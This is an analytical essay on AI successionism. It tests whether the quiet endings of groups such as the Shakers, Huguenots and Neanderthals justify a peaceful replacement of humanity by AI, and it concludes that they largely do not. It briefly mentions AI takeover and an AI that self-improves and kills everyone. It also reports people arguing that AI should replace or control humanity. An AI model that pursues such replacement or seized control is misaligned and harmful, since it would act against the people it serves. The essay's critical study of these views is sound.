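# Why peaceful endings of human groups may not license the peaceful ending of humanity

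## What peaceful AI succession means, and how human groups have ended quietly

Successionism is the view that it would be acceptable, or even good, for artificial intelligence to replace humanity. This could happen through a violent takeover, but some successionists have in mind a peaceful succession, meaning one without killing or force. People would have fewer and fewer children, or none at all, and AI systems would carry on after the last humans had died of old age.

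Some human groups have ended in ways that look a little like peaceful AI succession. Celibate religious communities have run out of members, minorities have married into the population around them, and languages have lost their last speakers because parents raised their children in another language. In many of these cases nobody did anything very wrong, and few people now regard the outcome as a catastrophe. The argument from precedent infers from such cases that humanity as a whole might end in the same way and leave the world to AI. How well it works depends partly on what exactly successionists propose.

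### Control and experience

Proponents of AI succession propose two different things. The first, about control, is that AI systems rather than people should steer the future. The second, about experience, is that AIs should replace humans as the beings whose lives matter, because a world containing only AIs could be at least as good as a human world.

Someone can want AI in control without wanting humans gone. In *Handing over humanity*, Ruxandra Teslo (2026) describes a position common among AI researchers in San Francisco, which she calls "handover". Humanity survives, perhaps in great comfort, but an AI decides where civilisation goes. She takes the blogger Scott Alexander to favour a strong version, in which people first satisfy themselves that a godlike AI is fully aligned (that it has the aims they hoped to give it) and then let it arrange the world as it sees fit. Teslo dislikes this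 future, but she distinguishes it from successionism because it doesn't require humans to die out. Someone can hardly want humans gone but still in control, since whatever steers the future after them would not be human.

The argument from precedent is about endings, so it applies mainly to the claim about experience. Someone who wants AI to govern a thriving human population does not need to cite celibate sects that died out.

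### Who holds such views

Daniel Faggella, an AI market researcher, has done more than most to organise successionists. Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026) describes an invitation-only symposium he held at the New York Academy of Sciences in September 2025 on the idea of a "Worthy Successor", an AI so impressive that people would want it to replace them. Staff from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI attended. Faggella compared humanity to a torch that carries the flame of consciousness, and asked whether it was the best carrier available. Afterwards, a researcher from a large AI company told Vox's reporter that it would be fine if humans did not survive, because the AIs had been trained on human text and the human spirit would in some sense live on in them. David Shapiro, who used to share Faggella's position, sums it up in *AI is not your tool or slave. It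 is your successor* (2026) as a moral duty to bring about a superior species and then step aside.

Richard Sutton, who shared the 2024 Turing Award for work on reinforcement learning (training by reward), argued in a September 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that succession is inevitable. His reasons were that no single authority runs the world, that researchers will find out how intelligence works, that they will not stop at the human level, and that the most intelligent beings tend to gain resources and power over time. He acknowledged that the successors might be augmented humans, and suggested that people could choose to regard AIs as their offspring and be proud of them. The economist Robin Hanson also counts AIs as descendants. Even if Sutton is right that succession will come, it does not follow that it will be peaceful, much less good.

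Elon Musk is the hardest case to classify. In 2014 he wrote on Twitter that he hoped humans were not just a "biological boot loader" for digital superintelligence. A bootloader is the small program that starts a computer and then hands over to the main system. *The Silicon Man*, a March 2026 essay by Ginevra Davis in Arena Magazine, opens with this remark. In 2015, in a quarrel that is part of the history of successionism, the Google co-founder Larry Page accused Musk of "speciesism" for objecting to digital minds taking over, according to Vox. But on 5 October 2026 Musk posted that spreading superintelligence to the stars is "a great success condition for a biological bootloader."

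Émile Torres's *Would the Singularity Foment War?* (2026) collected some of the reactions. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus concluded that Musk, the world's richest man, was "ready to replace humans with machines", and Dean Ball of OpenAI also thought Musk was talking about a successor species. Teslo thinks Musk has made his peace with the possibility. IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Says Humanity Serving as Biological Bootloader for Machine Intelligence* (2026) interpreted Musk more mildly, as recasting his old warning as a kind of success while keeping his worries about safety.

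The post alone cannot settle this, because Musk did not say what happens to the bootloader afterwards. His later remarks suggest that he does not favor replacement. In an interview that Tablet magazine released on 1 December 2026, he again allowed that humans may be only a bootloader, but he said he was on "team human" and described the ideal outcome as a superintelligence that watches over people (虎嗅网, *马斯克最新访谈*, 2026, in Chinese translation). That is closer to coexistence, or perhaps to handover, than to anything Page or Faggella wants.

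It is unclear how many people hold this view. Vox calls it highly influential and says it is not fringe. Teslo has overheard people in San Francisco say that it would be acceptable for humanity to disappear if something better took over, but doubts that the position is common. Shapiro describes a growing but small chorus. These are impressions, gathered mostly among people close to the AI industry. They are compatible, because a small group can have a lot of influence if its members build the technology.

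### Torres's objection to the word

Torres (2026), a philosopher and persistent critic of these ideas, argues in *“AI Successionism” Is Dangerously Misleading* that "successionism" is a misleading label because it covers only people who want newly built, autonomous AIs to displace humanity. Many others in Silicon Valley reject that idea but want humans to turn themselves into "posthumans" by merging with machines or uploading their minds to computers. On Torres's account, *Homo sapiens* would disappear in either case, and a journalist who writes only about AI successionists will miss the larger group.

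*Digital Eugenics and the Extinction of Humanity* (Torres, 2025) recounts an exchange in which the columnist Ross Douthat asked the investor Peter Thiel whether the human race should endure. Thiel hesitated for some time before saying yes, and added that he wanted people to be able to change their hearts, minds and whole bodies. Whether that amounts to the survival of the human race depends on what one means by it.

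Torres distinguishes a "replacement view", on which posthumans should supplant humans, from a "coexistence view", on which the two should live side by side. Torres argues that coexistence would collapse into replacement, since posthumans would have no reason to keep a species that was useless to them and used up resources. This seems too quick, because it is a prediction about what very different beings would want, and people spend a fair amount on preserving animals and places that are useless to them. But the underlying point stands, and it matters for the precedents. A humanity that gradually merged with machines would end much as an assimilated minority does, through descendants who have become something else, while an AI that displaced humanity from outside would not be descended from humans in this way.

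### Shiller's case for replacement

The clearest argument for a peaceful succession, the philosopher Derek Shiller's *In Defense of Artificial Replacement*, appeared in the journal *Bioethics* in 2017, before the present wave of enthusiasm. Shiller makes two assumptions that he does not try to prove. The first is that people will be able to create artificial minds that resemble natural ones in every morally relevant way, including consciousness, creativity and the capacity for happiness and relationships. The second is that designers could comparatively easily spare these minds what makes human lives go badly. People age, want things they cannot have and treat each other cruelly because evolution shaped human bodies for survival, not well-being.

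He adds a moral premise, the Future Beneficence Principle, to these assumptions. Under this principle, if we can greatly improve the well-being of future generations with comparatively little sacrifice, we should do so, even if our action changes who those future beings are.

Large decisions about the future affect who meets whom and when they have children, and so which people are born. Suppose a generation burns fuel freely and leaves a hotter planet. The people who suffer from the heat would mostly not have existed had their ancestors been more careful, so it is hard to say that the choice made any of them worse off. Most of us still think the choice was wrong. Shiller concludes that a ban on harming the future must be a ban on choosing a future with less well-being over one with more, rather than a ban on lowering particular people's well-being. But then, he argues, we should expect an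 equal duty to choose the better future when doing so requires little sacrifice from us. He also considers whether the moral difference between doing harm and allowing it could block this step, and finds that distinction too shaky to rely on.

Shiller then argues that human lives fall far short of the best lives possible, and that artificial lives could come much closer. Land, energy and raw materials are limited, and what supports humans could instead support artificial creatures who live better and need less. So, once such creatures are possible, we should "engineer the extinction of the human race" and devote the resources to them. Shiller calls this the Artificial Replacement Thesis.

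Shiller names three ways to resist his argument: perhaps nobody can create artificial minds, or know that they have done so; perhaps human beings have irreplaceable value; or perhaps we owe future generations very little. He allows that a sceptic may treat the whole argument as a reason to reject one of its assumptions. The argument is also vulnerable because the Future Beneficence Principle is about future *generations*, so it supports replacement only if artificial creatures count as generations of ours, as grandchildren do. Shiller thinks it morally irrelevant that such creatures would be made of silicon and that nobody would give birth to them, but many of his readers will disagree.

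Shiller's conditions make this a case for *peaceful* succession. Nobody may force the change on people now living, and nobody has to commit suicide. Humanity would end either by generational replacement, in which people have artificial children instead of natural ones, or by dwindling, with each generation much smaller than the last. The principle asks only for small sacrifices, so this would have to happen in relative comfort, and Shiller expects that the last humans would have their artificial progeny for company. He doesn't want to bar anyone from having natural children, and a right to reproductive autonomy may give people the final say. He claims that replacing ourselves would be the good and decent thing to do, but leaves open whether humanity would do wrong by staying.

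If everyone switched to artificial children, the last humans would die within about a century, but petering out would take far longer. Torres (2025), in *If Artificial Superintelligence Were to Cause Our Extinction*, points out that petering out would not require everyone to be childless, because a population whose fertility stays below replacement level eventually disappears, and a species needs a minimum number of members to remain viable, perhaps as few as 150 or as many as 40,000. If every couple had one child, each generation would be half the size of the one before, and a world of 8.3 billion people would need about eighteen generations, or more than five centuries, to fall below the higher figure. Throughout that time, a single community that kept having large families could keep the species alive, and on Shiller's terms nobody could stop it.

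He also answers the objection that humans add to the world's diversity by conceding that a token number of people could live on in small communities. Humanity would then be drastically reduced but not extinct.

### Terminal and final extinction

People disagree about whether Shiller's future would count as human extinction because they mean different things by "humanity". Elizabeth Finneron-Burns notes in *‘Humanity’* that philosophers writing about extinction have never agreed on one sense of the word. Most people, according to Torres (2025) in *Four Key Concepts in Existential Health Care Ethics*, think of the species *Homo sapiens*. Many futurists also include any successors the species may have, even entirely nonbiological ones, and some require these successors to have a moral status comparable to ours. Two people can therefore agree that human extinction would be terrible while one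 of them looks forward to the disappearance of every human being.

Two of Torres's terms remove the ambiguity. Terminal extinction is the permanent disappearance of *Homo sapiens*, whether or not it has successors, and final extinction is terminal extinction without successors. Peaceful succession, if completed, would be a terminal extinction that its supporters expect not to be final. But if the machines left behind had no inner life, or for some other reason could not count as successors, humanity would have undergone final extinction by mistake.

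### Four quiet endings

*Homo sapiens* has never experienced either, so the precedents come from smaller groups. A group ends when it has no living members, and a language ends when it has no living speakers, regardless of what happened to their relatives. Leaving aside massacre, epidemic and expulsion, this has happened in four main ways, though in two of the examples below the ending is not yet complete.

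The Shakers, an American Christian sect, had several thousand members in the mid-nineteenth century. Because they were celibate, their villages closed one after another, and only a handful of members remain, all at Sabbathday Lake in Maine. The Parsis, India's long-established Zoroastrian community, shrank from about 114,000 people in 1941 to about 57,000 in 2011, mainly because of low fertility. The Huguenots, French Protestants who fled to Britain and the American colonies in the late seventeenth century, assimilated within a few generations as they married their neighbours and joined local churches, and they ceased to be a separate people. Manx ended as a mother tongue in 1974, when its last native speaker, Ned Maddrell, died. The people of the Isle of Man had long since shifted to English.

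According to the disanalogy argument, endings like these were tolerable because the rest of humanity continued. Relatives and neighbours lived on and could take in the group's genes, its work and some of what its members had cared about. If humanity ended, no other people would be left to do this, so the gentle endings of groups cannot show that humanity's ending would be tolerable too.

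## The argument from small groups to the whole species, and two ways it can fail

The disanalogy argument is a reply, so it helps to have the argument it replies to written out. As premises and a conclusion, the argument from precedent looks like this:

1. Some human groups have ended peacefully.
2. These endings involved no grave wrong and no grave loss.
3. They involved none because they were peaceful.
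4. Humanity could end peacefully too, and leave the world to AI.
5. Therefore, humanity could end without grave wrong or loss.

A descendant of Manx speakers might reject premise 2, and premise 4 assumes there are no holdouts who decline to join and go on having children. Even if we grant both, premise 3 is the weak point. It is easy to leave unstated, but the argument needs it to connect what happened to the Shakers with what would happen to the species.

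Nobody seems to have published the argument in this form, so it is reconstructed here from a mostly implicit idea. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) notes that some successionists explicitly oppose torment and destruction but remain open to replacement, and the argument would suit them. Shiller does not mention any group that has died out, and his case does not depend on such precedents because it rests on the quality of artificial lives.

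Robin Hanson comes closest, in a post written for his blog, Overcoming Bias, when ChatGPT was new. His precedent is the ordinary turnover of generations and cultures. Human cultures have changed greatly over the last 100,000 years, and Hanson expects technological and economic change to speed up more than fiftyfold within about a century. So he expects our descendants to soon hold values very different from ours, whether or not anyone builds AI. He compares this future with one in which a single AI suddenly improves itself, takes over and kills everyone, and finds the two surprisingly similar. One difference he lists is that AI descendants would come from "metal and math" instead of sex and parenting, and he asks whether that can matter so much.

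A reader replied that Hanson had not highlighted that "all humans die" in only one of the two futures. This is the disanalogy argument, because cultures have replaced one another many times, but the people who took over were always human. Hanson answers by asking how sure anyone can be that fast-changing human descendants would spare their elders. That is a fair question about how much we should fear our descendants, but it does not make the two endings alike.

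### How to test an analogy

The argument from precedent is an argument by analogy. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* gives the general form: two things are alike in certain respects and one has a further feature, so the other plausibly has it too. Here, humanity resembles a group that ended quietly, and that group's ending was acceptable, so a quiet end to humanity would plausibly be acceptable too.

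Such an argument can't be judged by counting similarities. Like the small groups, humanity consists of people, has cultures and could stop having children, but similarities support a conclusion only if they are relevant to it. The philosopher Peter Achinstein gives an example. "Has the same colour as" among swans and "has the same length as" among line segments share a logical property: if A matches B and B matches C, then A matches C. Swans of the same colour also tend to gather in groups, but nobody would conclude that line segments of the same length do so, because the shared property has nothing to do with flocking.

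The philosopher of science Mary Hesse proposed stricter conditions in 1966. The feature we carry over must be causally connected to the known similarities, and the two cases must not differ in anything essential to that connection. For example, physicists once modelled heat conduction on fluid flow. On Hesse's account, this analogy became unacceptable when they discovered that heat is not conserved, because conservation was central to the theory of fluid flow.

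Paul Bartha's 2010 account also starts from the connection within the known case, but it allows connections that are not causal, such as a mathematical proof. Whoever offers the analogy must first state what links the known similarities to the further feature. The new case must then have no "critical disanalogy", meaning a difference that would break this link. Bartha's account fits moral arguments better than Hesse's, because peacefulness does not cause an ending to be acceptable in the way a flame causes water to boil. It is supposed to be the reason the ending is acceptable, and premise 3 is where the argument from precedent includes this claim.

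### Was it the peace or the survivors?

Every quiet ending we know of was peaceful and took place while the rest of humanity continued, so we cannot tell from these cases alone which feature mattered. Violent endings help a little, because when conquerors wiped out a people, the rest of humanity continued and the ending was still an atrocity. The survival of other people is therefore not enough to make a group's ending acceptable, and peacefulness clearly matters. To confirm that peacefulness is enough by itself, as premise 3 requires, we would need a case of a peaceful ending with nobody left outside, and no such case exists.

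In *The Communistic Societies of the United States* (1875), the journalist Charles Nordhoff describes visiting the Shakers at Mount Lebanon, New York. He met a cheerful Scotsman of seventy-three who had been a Shaker for forty years and thought his life a success, because he had been "living out the highest aspirations my mind was capable of." Now suppose that everyone outside the Shaker villages had quietly died out years earlier, leaving this man and his companions as the last humans. He might be just as cheerful, nobody would have wronged him, and he would die at the same age. If premise 3 is right, our verdict on the end of the Shakers should hardly change.

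Most people would probably think it far more serious. A successionist can answer that reactions to invented cases are weak evidence. Shiller attributes the wish that there should always be humans to an attachment to our own species, for which he sees no strong justification. He may be right, but he would have to show this by argument, because the historical cases do not bear on it.

### From "each may" to "all may"

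Another argument treats humanity as the sum of its groups rather than as one more group. If it is permissible for each group to end, perhaps it is permissible for all of them to end.

In a hypothetical group of ten villages with a hundred people each, any village may dissolve if its residents move to the others. Nine villages can close one after another, leaving all thousand people housed in the tenth. The tenth cannot close under this rule because its people have nowhere to go. At the start, the rule allowed any one village to dissolve, including the tenth, but it never allowed all ten to, because another village had to remain. That condition is easy to overlook because it was met in each of the first nine closures.

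This fits the Huguenots better than the Shakers, who mostly did not move. The Shakers' ending is more like one person's decision to have no children.

The Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick wrote in *Methods of Ethics* that for a utilitarian, who judges acts by the happiness they produce, a universal refusal to have children would be "the greatest of conceivable crimes". Yet he did not condemn individual celibates, because he saw no danger that too many people would follow their example. An army marching across a bridge may break it, but that does not mean a single traveller who crosses tends to destroy it.

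Sidgwick had to square this with Kant's principle that a right action is one whose rule we could will everyone to follow. He did so by writing the exception into the rule. "I may remain celibate" might be disastrous as a universal law, but everyone can accept the rule "I may remain celibate, given that few others will." He also thought it safe to announce this permission, because hearing that celibacy is allowed does not weaken people's desire to marry. Lying was different, he thought, because if everyone came to believe it was legitimate, the sentiment against it would decay and lying would no longer be an exception.

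So the celibate's permission, like the village's, depends on a condition that no longer holds if everyone plans to stop having children. This does not show that the plan is wrong. Sidgwick objected to the loss of happiness, and he said that his verdict assumed the common belief that human happiness is superior to that of other animals. If the machines that came after us were much happier than we are, they might be preferable by his own reasoning. But he does rule out inferring that everyone may be childless from the fact that one person may.

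People who favour human extinction, or would at least accept it, do not always take this shortcut. Simon Knutsson (2022), who starts from the view that extinction would be less bad than continued existence, writes that one person's childlessness might be considered obviously permissible. But he treats childlessness on the scale that extinction would require as a different and perhaps unrealistic idea, and he is writing about extinction without replacement. The Voluntary Human Extinction Movement, whose slogan is "May we live long and die out", asks the whole species to stop breeding. It argues that the biosphere would then recover, which is a reason for everyone to stop, though one can reject it.

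The Shakers' *A Summary View of the Millennial Church*, first published in 1823, addresses the objection that if the whole world became celibate, the human race would be gone in little more than a hundred years. The Shakers could easily have answered that most people would never join. Instead, they called the worry a hypocritical cover for lust, and pointed out that leading Christians approved of wars that killed millions without fearing for the survival of the race. They also firmly believed that the world would end, by a purifying fire that had already begun to burn in believers.

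Half a century later Elder Frederick Evans, the best-known Shaker of his day, told Nordhoff something closer to Sidgwick's view. He wanted an order of celibates in every Protestant community, for the many people whose conscience would welcome it. By then the Shakers nearly always declined to take in children and looked to religious revivals in the outside world for new members. So although everyone could in principle become a Shaker, the society relied in practice on other people to have children.

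### When the parts do tell us about the whole

The fallacy of composition is inferring that a whole has some property just because each of its parts does. For example, a ballroom floor can be large even though every tile in it is small. Reasoning from parts to whole does sometimes work. If every tile is red, the floor is red too, because its colour depends only on the colours of the tiles, while its size also depends on how many tiles there are.

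If every community on Earth died out without anybody killing anyone, then humanity would have died out without killing. Peacefulness more or less carries over from the groups to the species, so the precedents can lend some support to premise 4. But each group also left behind relatives and neighbours in other groups, which humanity as a whole could not do. The ending of the last group might even matter more than all the earlier endings combined, as Derek Parfit thought when he compared the death of 99 per cent of humanity with the death of everyone.

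### Undermining and reversal

A critic of the argument from precedent can *undermine* it by showing that the precedents give no support to the claim that humanity could end acceptably, or *reverse* it by showing that they are evidence against a gentle succession. Critics should be clear about which they mean, because a reversal is much harder to establish.

The critic only has to make it plausible that the group endings were acceptable partly because other people survived. That is enough for a critical disanalogy in Bartha's sense, since nobody would survive the end of humanity. Peaceful succession might still be a good idea, but its supporters would need a different argument for it.

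Even if group endings were acceptable because humanity continued, it doesn't follow that humanity's own ending would be unacceptable, just as someone who survived a fall because of deep snow might also have survived by landing in water. To establish a reversal, the critic needs to show that even the gentlest group endings involved a serious loss, that only the surrounding humanity limited this loss, and that AI could not do the same. In a footnote to *A good exit*, the philosopher Toby Handfield suggests why the last claim is uncertain. He thinks that later achievements by non-humans can benefit us provided that there is some cultural continuity between their work and ours, but that the same achievements by unrelated aliens would not.

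An example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates a reversal. The planetary scientist Christopher McKay noted that microbes live in frozen lakes in Antarctica, so simple life might also exist on Mars. Antarctica and present-day Mars are both very cold, but this similarity doesn't support the argument, because cold is bad for life and the microbes survive in spite of it. Mars was warmer 3.5 billion years ago, and so less like Antarctica, but it was probably a better place to look for life. The ending of a group may be like the cold, a bad thing that the Shakers and the Huguenots got through tolerably well because they had help from outside. If so, the fact that humanity would also be ending is no reason to expect it to fare as well.

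We cannot tell from the precedents whether ending is like the cold. The Shakers' answer to their critics counts slightly against a reversal, because they did not think their way of life needed other people to carry on after them. But their reasons were theological, and few successionists would want to rely on them.

### What a precedent can still prove

A successionist's best answer is to claim only that an ending is not wrong *merely as an ending*, instead of concluding that humanity's peaceful ending would be acceptable. By a common rule of thumb, an analogy is more plausible when its conclusion is weaker. One clear case is enough to establish the weaker claim. The Shakers' differences from humanity also stop mattering, because the Shakers now serve as a counterexample to a general principle and not as an analogy.

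I think this answer is correct but does not achieve much.

Suppose someone thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that the ending of any group is a grave matter, however peaceful; a 60 per cent chance that only humanity's ending is, because nobody would remain; and a 30 per cent chance that neither is. If we accept premise 2, the peaceful endings of small groups rule out the first possibility. The other two keep their proportions, so the second rises to about 67 per cent and the third to about 33. The successionist has gained three percentage points, and would gain even less from someone who never took the first possibility seriously, as most people probably don't. A reversal is difficult because the Shakers' ending would be tolerable under both remaining possibilities, so it cannot be evidence for one over the other.

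Anyone who wants to show that *humanity's* ending would not be bad as such has to argue for that directly, as some philosophers have. James Lenman (2002), in *On becoming extinct*, argues that it does not matter from an impersonal point of view when humanity disappears, and Shiller cites him for this. Handfield argues that the stars will eventually go out, so the alternative to extinction is only a later extinction. He sets aside famine and war, because we have reason to spare people that suffering whether or not the species lasts longer. He then compares a large population that lasts a short time with a small one that lasts much longer. Each life in one has an equally good counterpart in the other, and he sees no reason to prefer the longer history.

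Neither Lenman nor Handfield thinks the people alive at the time should be indifferent to extinction. Lenman holds that wanting successors who will think about us and our work can be a central and virtuous part of an ethical life. Handfield accepts that additional good lives would make the world better, but he thinks the greatest harm of extinction falls on the last generations, whose projects nobody will continue. A gentle extinction would not remove that harm.

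## What ended groups left behind in people, genes, work and property

The disanalogy argument assumes that groups such as the Shakers and the Huguenots left something to the surrounding humanity, meaning the people outside a group who live on after it ends. Whether they did is a question of fact, and the answer differs for descendants, genes, work and property.

### Family lines

People who have children in a population that lasts will probably become ancestors of everyone in it, because everybody has two parents. If the population stays the same size, each person has on average two children, four grandchildren and eight great-grandchildren. A family line that survives its first few generations therefore keeps roughly doubling until it includes almost everyone.

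Most lines that fail do so early, and a simple branching model gives the odds. Suppose the number of children varies randomly around an average of two, in the pattern that statisticians call a Poisson distribution. About 14 per cent of people then have no children, 27 per cent have one, another 27 per cent have two, and the rest have more. Call the chance that a person's line eventually dies out *q*. The line of someone with three children dies out only if all three children's lines do, and the chance of that is q × q × q. Averaging over every possible number of children gives

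q = e^(2(q − 1))

and the solution is about 0.20. (The equation also holds at q = 1, but the chance of dying out is the smaller solution.) So about four people in five have a line that lasts. Most of the others never had children at all, and among people with at least one child the figure is about 92 per cent.

Derrida, Manrubia and Zanette reach the same proportion by working backwards in *On the genealogy of a population of biparental individuals*. Thirty-three generations back, less than a thousand years ago, the family tree of anyone alive today has about 8.5 billion places. Far fewer people were alive then, so the same ancestors must appear many times, and different people's trees must overlap. In their model of a closed population with random pairing, about 80 per cent of the people alive far enough back are ancestors of everyone in the present population, and the other 20 per cent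 have no living descendants. Going back in time, two people's trees change from almost entirely different to almost identical within a span of 14 generations, however large the population is.

Suppose a celibate Shaker with no descendants had two siblings who stayed in the outside world and lived ordinary lives. Each sibling's line has a 0.20 probability of dying out, so the chance that at least one lasts is 1 − 0.20², or about 0.96. Someone with two children has the same chance of leaving a lasting line. Nephews and nieces are more distant relatives than children, but the Shaker's parents still almost certainly become ancestors of everyone.

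This calculation treats the siblings' outcomes as independent, which is wrong when a whole family joins. *1 Of 3 Remaining Shakers Dies In Maine At Age 89* (Sharon, 2017) reports that Sister Frances Carr was ten when hard times forced her mother to hand her and a younger sister over to the Shakers at Sabbathday Lake. Their five older siblings already lived there. If all seven had stayed for life, their parents' line would have ended with them. Carr did stay, but Central Maine reported that her nieces were with her when she died, so at least one of her siblings must have had children.

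### Common ancestors

In 1999 the statistician Joseph Chang calculated that in a population of *n* people who pair at random, the most recent ancestor shared by everybody lived about log₂ *n* generations ago, where log₂ *n* is the number of times you must double 1 to reach *n*. That is around 20 generations for a million people and 33 for eight billion, as Hawks illustrates in *When did humankind's last common ancestor live?*. Chang also found that about 1.77 times as far back, every person was either an ancestor of everyone now alive or of none of them, as the genealogy site Humphrys Family Tree explains. For a population of a million, that point is about 35 generations back.

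Real people mostly marry others who live nearby and share their language or religion, rather than pairing at random. Oceans have also separated some populations for a very long time. Humans had reached Australia and New Guinea by 50,000 years ago.

*Modelling the recent common ancestry of all living humans* (Rohde, Olson and Chang, 2004) tries to allow for this with two models. The first is mathematical and divides people into groups that only occasionally exchange members. Olson's *Research on Ancestry* compares this to a "small world" network, in which clusters with only a few links between them can behave much like a single tight cluster. The second is a computer simulation that tries to follow the history of population growth and migration more closely. The result, according to NPR's *Researchers track humans to common ancestor* (2004), is that all living people share an ancestor who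 lived just 3,500 years ago. In these models, everyone alive today also has exactly the same ancestors among the people who lived a few thousand years before that.

I would trust the pattern more than the date. The date depends on how often people moved between remote places in prehistory, which nobody can measure well, and one population that stayed completely isolated for longer would make it earlier. But even a very small amount of mixing spreads ancestry widely, which is what matters for groups that ended by marrying out. A Huguenot couple who reached London in 1690 lived about eleven generations ago. If the number of their descendants doubled each generation, they have about two thousand today. Nearly all of these descendants also have ancestors who were not Huguenots, and many don't know that they have Huguenot ancestors.

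To leave descendants, a group must also have mixed with others before it ended. If its members married no outsiders and had no relatives elsewhere, it leaves none, however long the rest of humanity lasts.

### Ancestors who left no genes

A person can be someone's distant ancestor without having passed on any DNA to them. A parent passes on half of their DNA to each child, so on average the share halves with each generation, falling to about a tenth of one per cent after ten generations. But children inherit DNA in long stretches, so one distant ancestor may have contributed several and another none.

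Matsen and Evans (2008), in *To what extent does genealogical ancestry imply genetic ancestry?*, describe a family tree of four people over three generations in which one person in the oldest generation is the most recent common ancestor of everybody in the youngest but passes on no genetic material to them. Gravel and Steel (2014), in *The existence and abundance of ghost ancestors in biparental populations*, proved that, under standard assumptions, larger populations will almost certainly include people who are ancestors of everyone but whose genes nobody has.

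So a particular Huguenot could be an ancestor of half of London and have left no biological trace there. A group's genes are more likely to survive than any one member's, because many members carry the same variants and because most human groups have few variants that are not also common outside the group. When the Shakers' villages emptied, the world lost very little genetic variety, even though the Shakers contributed no children.

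### The Neanderthals

Absorbed groups include a different kind of human, the Neanderthals. They lived in Europe and western Asia for hundreds of thousands of years and disappeared roughly 40,000 years ago, after modern humans had arrived. People whose ancestry lies mostly outside Africa get about 1 to 2 per cent of their DNA from Neanderthals. Different people carry different pieces, so humanity as a whole has kept more of the Neanderthal genome than any individual.

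Amadei, Lin and Fattorini (2025), in *A simple analytical model for Neanderthal disappearance due to genetic dilution*, ask whether interbreeding alone could have made the Neanderthals disappear. They model many small Neanderthal communities of constant size. Every so often, a few modern humans from a much larger population replace an equal number of residents and have children with the rest. Neither group has an advantage in survival or fertility. If newcomers make up a fraction χ of the breeding adults each time, the Neanderthal share of the gene pool after *j* arrivals is (1 − χ)^j.

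Suppose modern humans join a Neanderthal community two at a time, each pair making up two of its thirty breeding adults. Ten pairs halve the Neanderthal share of the community's ancestry. After about 77 pairs, 99 per cent of people have only the modern human version of any given gene. With one pair arriving every 150 years, this takes about 11,500 years. Amadei and colleagues find that newcomers making up between 0.8 and 8 per cent of the breeding adults would complete the process within 10,000 to 30,000 years. Nobody has to go childless or die young for this to happen, and nobody would have noticed at any point that the Neanderthals were ending.

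The model shows that absorption could have happened, but there are reasons to doubt it was the main cause. Some researchers think the two populations overlapped in Europe for only 5,000 to 6,000 years. In that case, the two newcomers in the example would have had to arrive about every 70 years instead of every 150. If dilution had been under way for thousands of years, we would also expect late Neanderthals to have had far more modern human ancestry. But a Neanderthal who lived about 40,000 years ago at Vindija, in Croatia, had only about 2 per cent, less than one from the Altai mountains who lived some 80,000 years earlier. Amadei and colleagues reply that geography or culture may have kept some communities isolated. That is possible, but then something other than absorption must have ended those communities.

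Other explanations of the Neanderthals' disappearance don't require modern humans to have been cleverer or better hunters. Vaesen, Scherjon and colleagues (2019), in *Inbreeding, Allee effects and stochasticity might be sufficient*, argue that Neanderthals may have died out because there were too few of them. Small populations suffer from inbreeding, difficulty finding mates (one of the "Allee effects" in the title) and bad luck, such as a run of years with mostly male births. Kolodny and Feldman (2017), in *A parsimonious neutral model suggests Neanderthal replacement was determined by migration*, emphasise repeated migration out of Africa. If one population keeps sending people and the other does not, chance alone will eventually favour the first. On either account, most Neanderthal communities could have died out, and the Neanderthal DNA that survives would come from a modest amount of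 interbreeding.

The argument from precedent does not depend much on which account is right. The Neanderthals are the nearest thing we have to a precedent for one kind of human giving way to another, and part of their genome survives because the newcomers could have children with them.

### What the Shakers are leaving

Celibate groups have to leave most of their inheritance in forms other than descendants. Sister June Carpenter, a Shaker, died at Sabbathday Lake on 3 November 2026, aged 88. Those remaining are Brother Arnold Hadd; Sister April Baxter, who came in 2025; and a novice, Mac Imes, who joined in 2026, according to Coast 93.1's *One of the Few Remaining Shakers Dies in New Gloucester at 88*. The Shakers had about 5,000 members at their height, and the house where the remaining few live has room for 70.

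The community at Sabbathday Lake still accepts converts, but joining is hard. According to WBUR's *With new member in Maine, the number of Shakers in the U.S* (2025), a candidate must be single, healthy, free of debt and without dependents, and can become a full member only after five years in the village. Many people find that it doesn't suit them, and the Sun Journal reports that close to 30 have joined and then left during Hadd's 47 years there.

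As a result, people who are not Shakers now do much of the work. The village relies on employees and volunteers to run its farm, herb garden and shop and to host thousands of visitors a year. A support group, the Friends of the Shakers, has more than a thousand members who share the Shakers' values but cannot commit to the life. The village director, Michael Graham, asked Hadd some thirty years ago whether he had what it took to join. Hadd told him, "Nay, you don't have the faith." Graham has worked there ever since. Most of the people who know how to run the village after the last Shaker dies will be non-Shakers like Graham, whoever owns the land and buildings.

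Carpenter spent much of her time preparing the Shakers' records for outsiders to inherit. Three Shakers are left, so nearly all the researchers who use the records will be outsiders. A trained librarian, she came to Sabbathday Lake in 1988 for the dedication of its library, volunteered to help with the catalogue, and joined the Shakers the following year. Her cataloguing opened the village's collections to researchers, according to WDBO's *Sister June Carpenter, one of the few remaining Shakers, dies in Maine* (2026).

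The same is true of Shaker furniture, architecture and music. Furniture makers copy the plain Shaker style, and many people who know the tune of "Simple Gifts" have never met a Shaker. When the Friends gather in the chapel at Sabbathday Lake to sing Shaker songs, most seem to know the words by heart. More outsiders than Shakers must now know these songs, so the death of the last Shaker would do little to stop people singing them.

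### Who looks after the last members

A celibate community that attracts few young converts grows old, and eventually has too few fit members to nurse the others. The Shakers have relied partly on outsiders for this care. Carpenter used to visit fellow Shakers in nursing homes, and one of them, Sister Minnie Green, died in such a home at 90, according to the Bangor Daily News. Carr died at home, with her nieces there as well as the community. The Shakers could give up having children and still have younger people to care for them in old age because their neighbours and relatives continued to have children.

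People outside the group helped while it was ending, as well as inheriting from it afterwards. Without their help, the last years of these elderly people would have been much less gentle.

### The Harmony Society in court

A second celibate community shows what can go wrong when a dying group is rich. George Rapp led the Harmony Society from Württemberg, in Germany, to Pennsylvania in the early 1800s. Its members pooled everything they owned, and in return the society promised to support them for life, including when they became "sick or unfit for labor." From about 1807, they also gave up sex. They prospered from wool, cotton and silk, and the Pennsylvania Historical and Museum Commission's *Manuscript Group 354* notes that Economy, their last home, was a pioneering centre of the American silk industry.

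In 1827 more than 500 members signed the society's articles. Membership fell to fewer than 300 by 1847, 45 in 1890 and eight by 1902. Meanwhile, the society's wealth grew to several million dollars, and hired workers did the labour that members no longer could.

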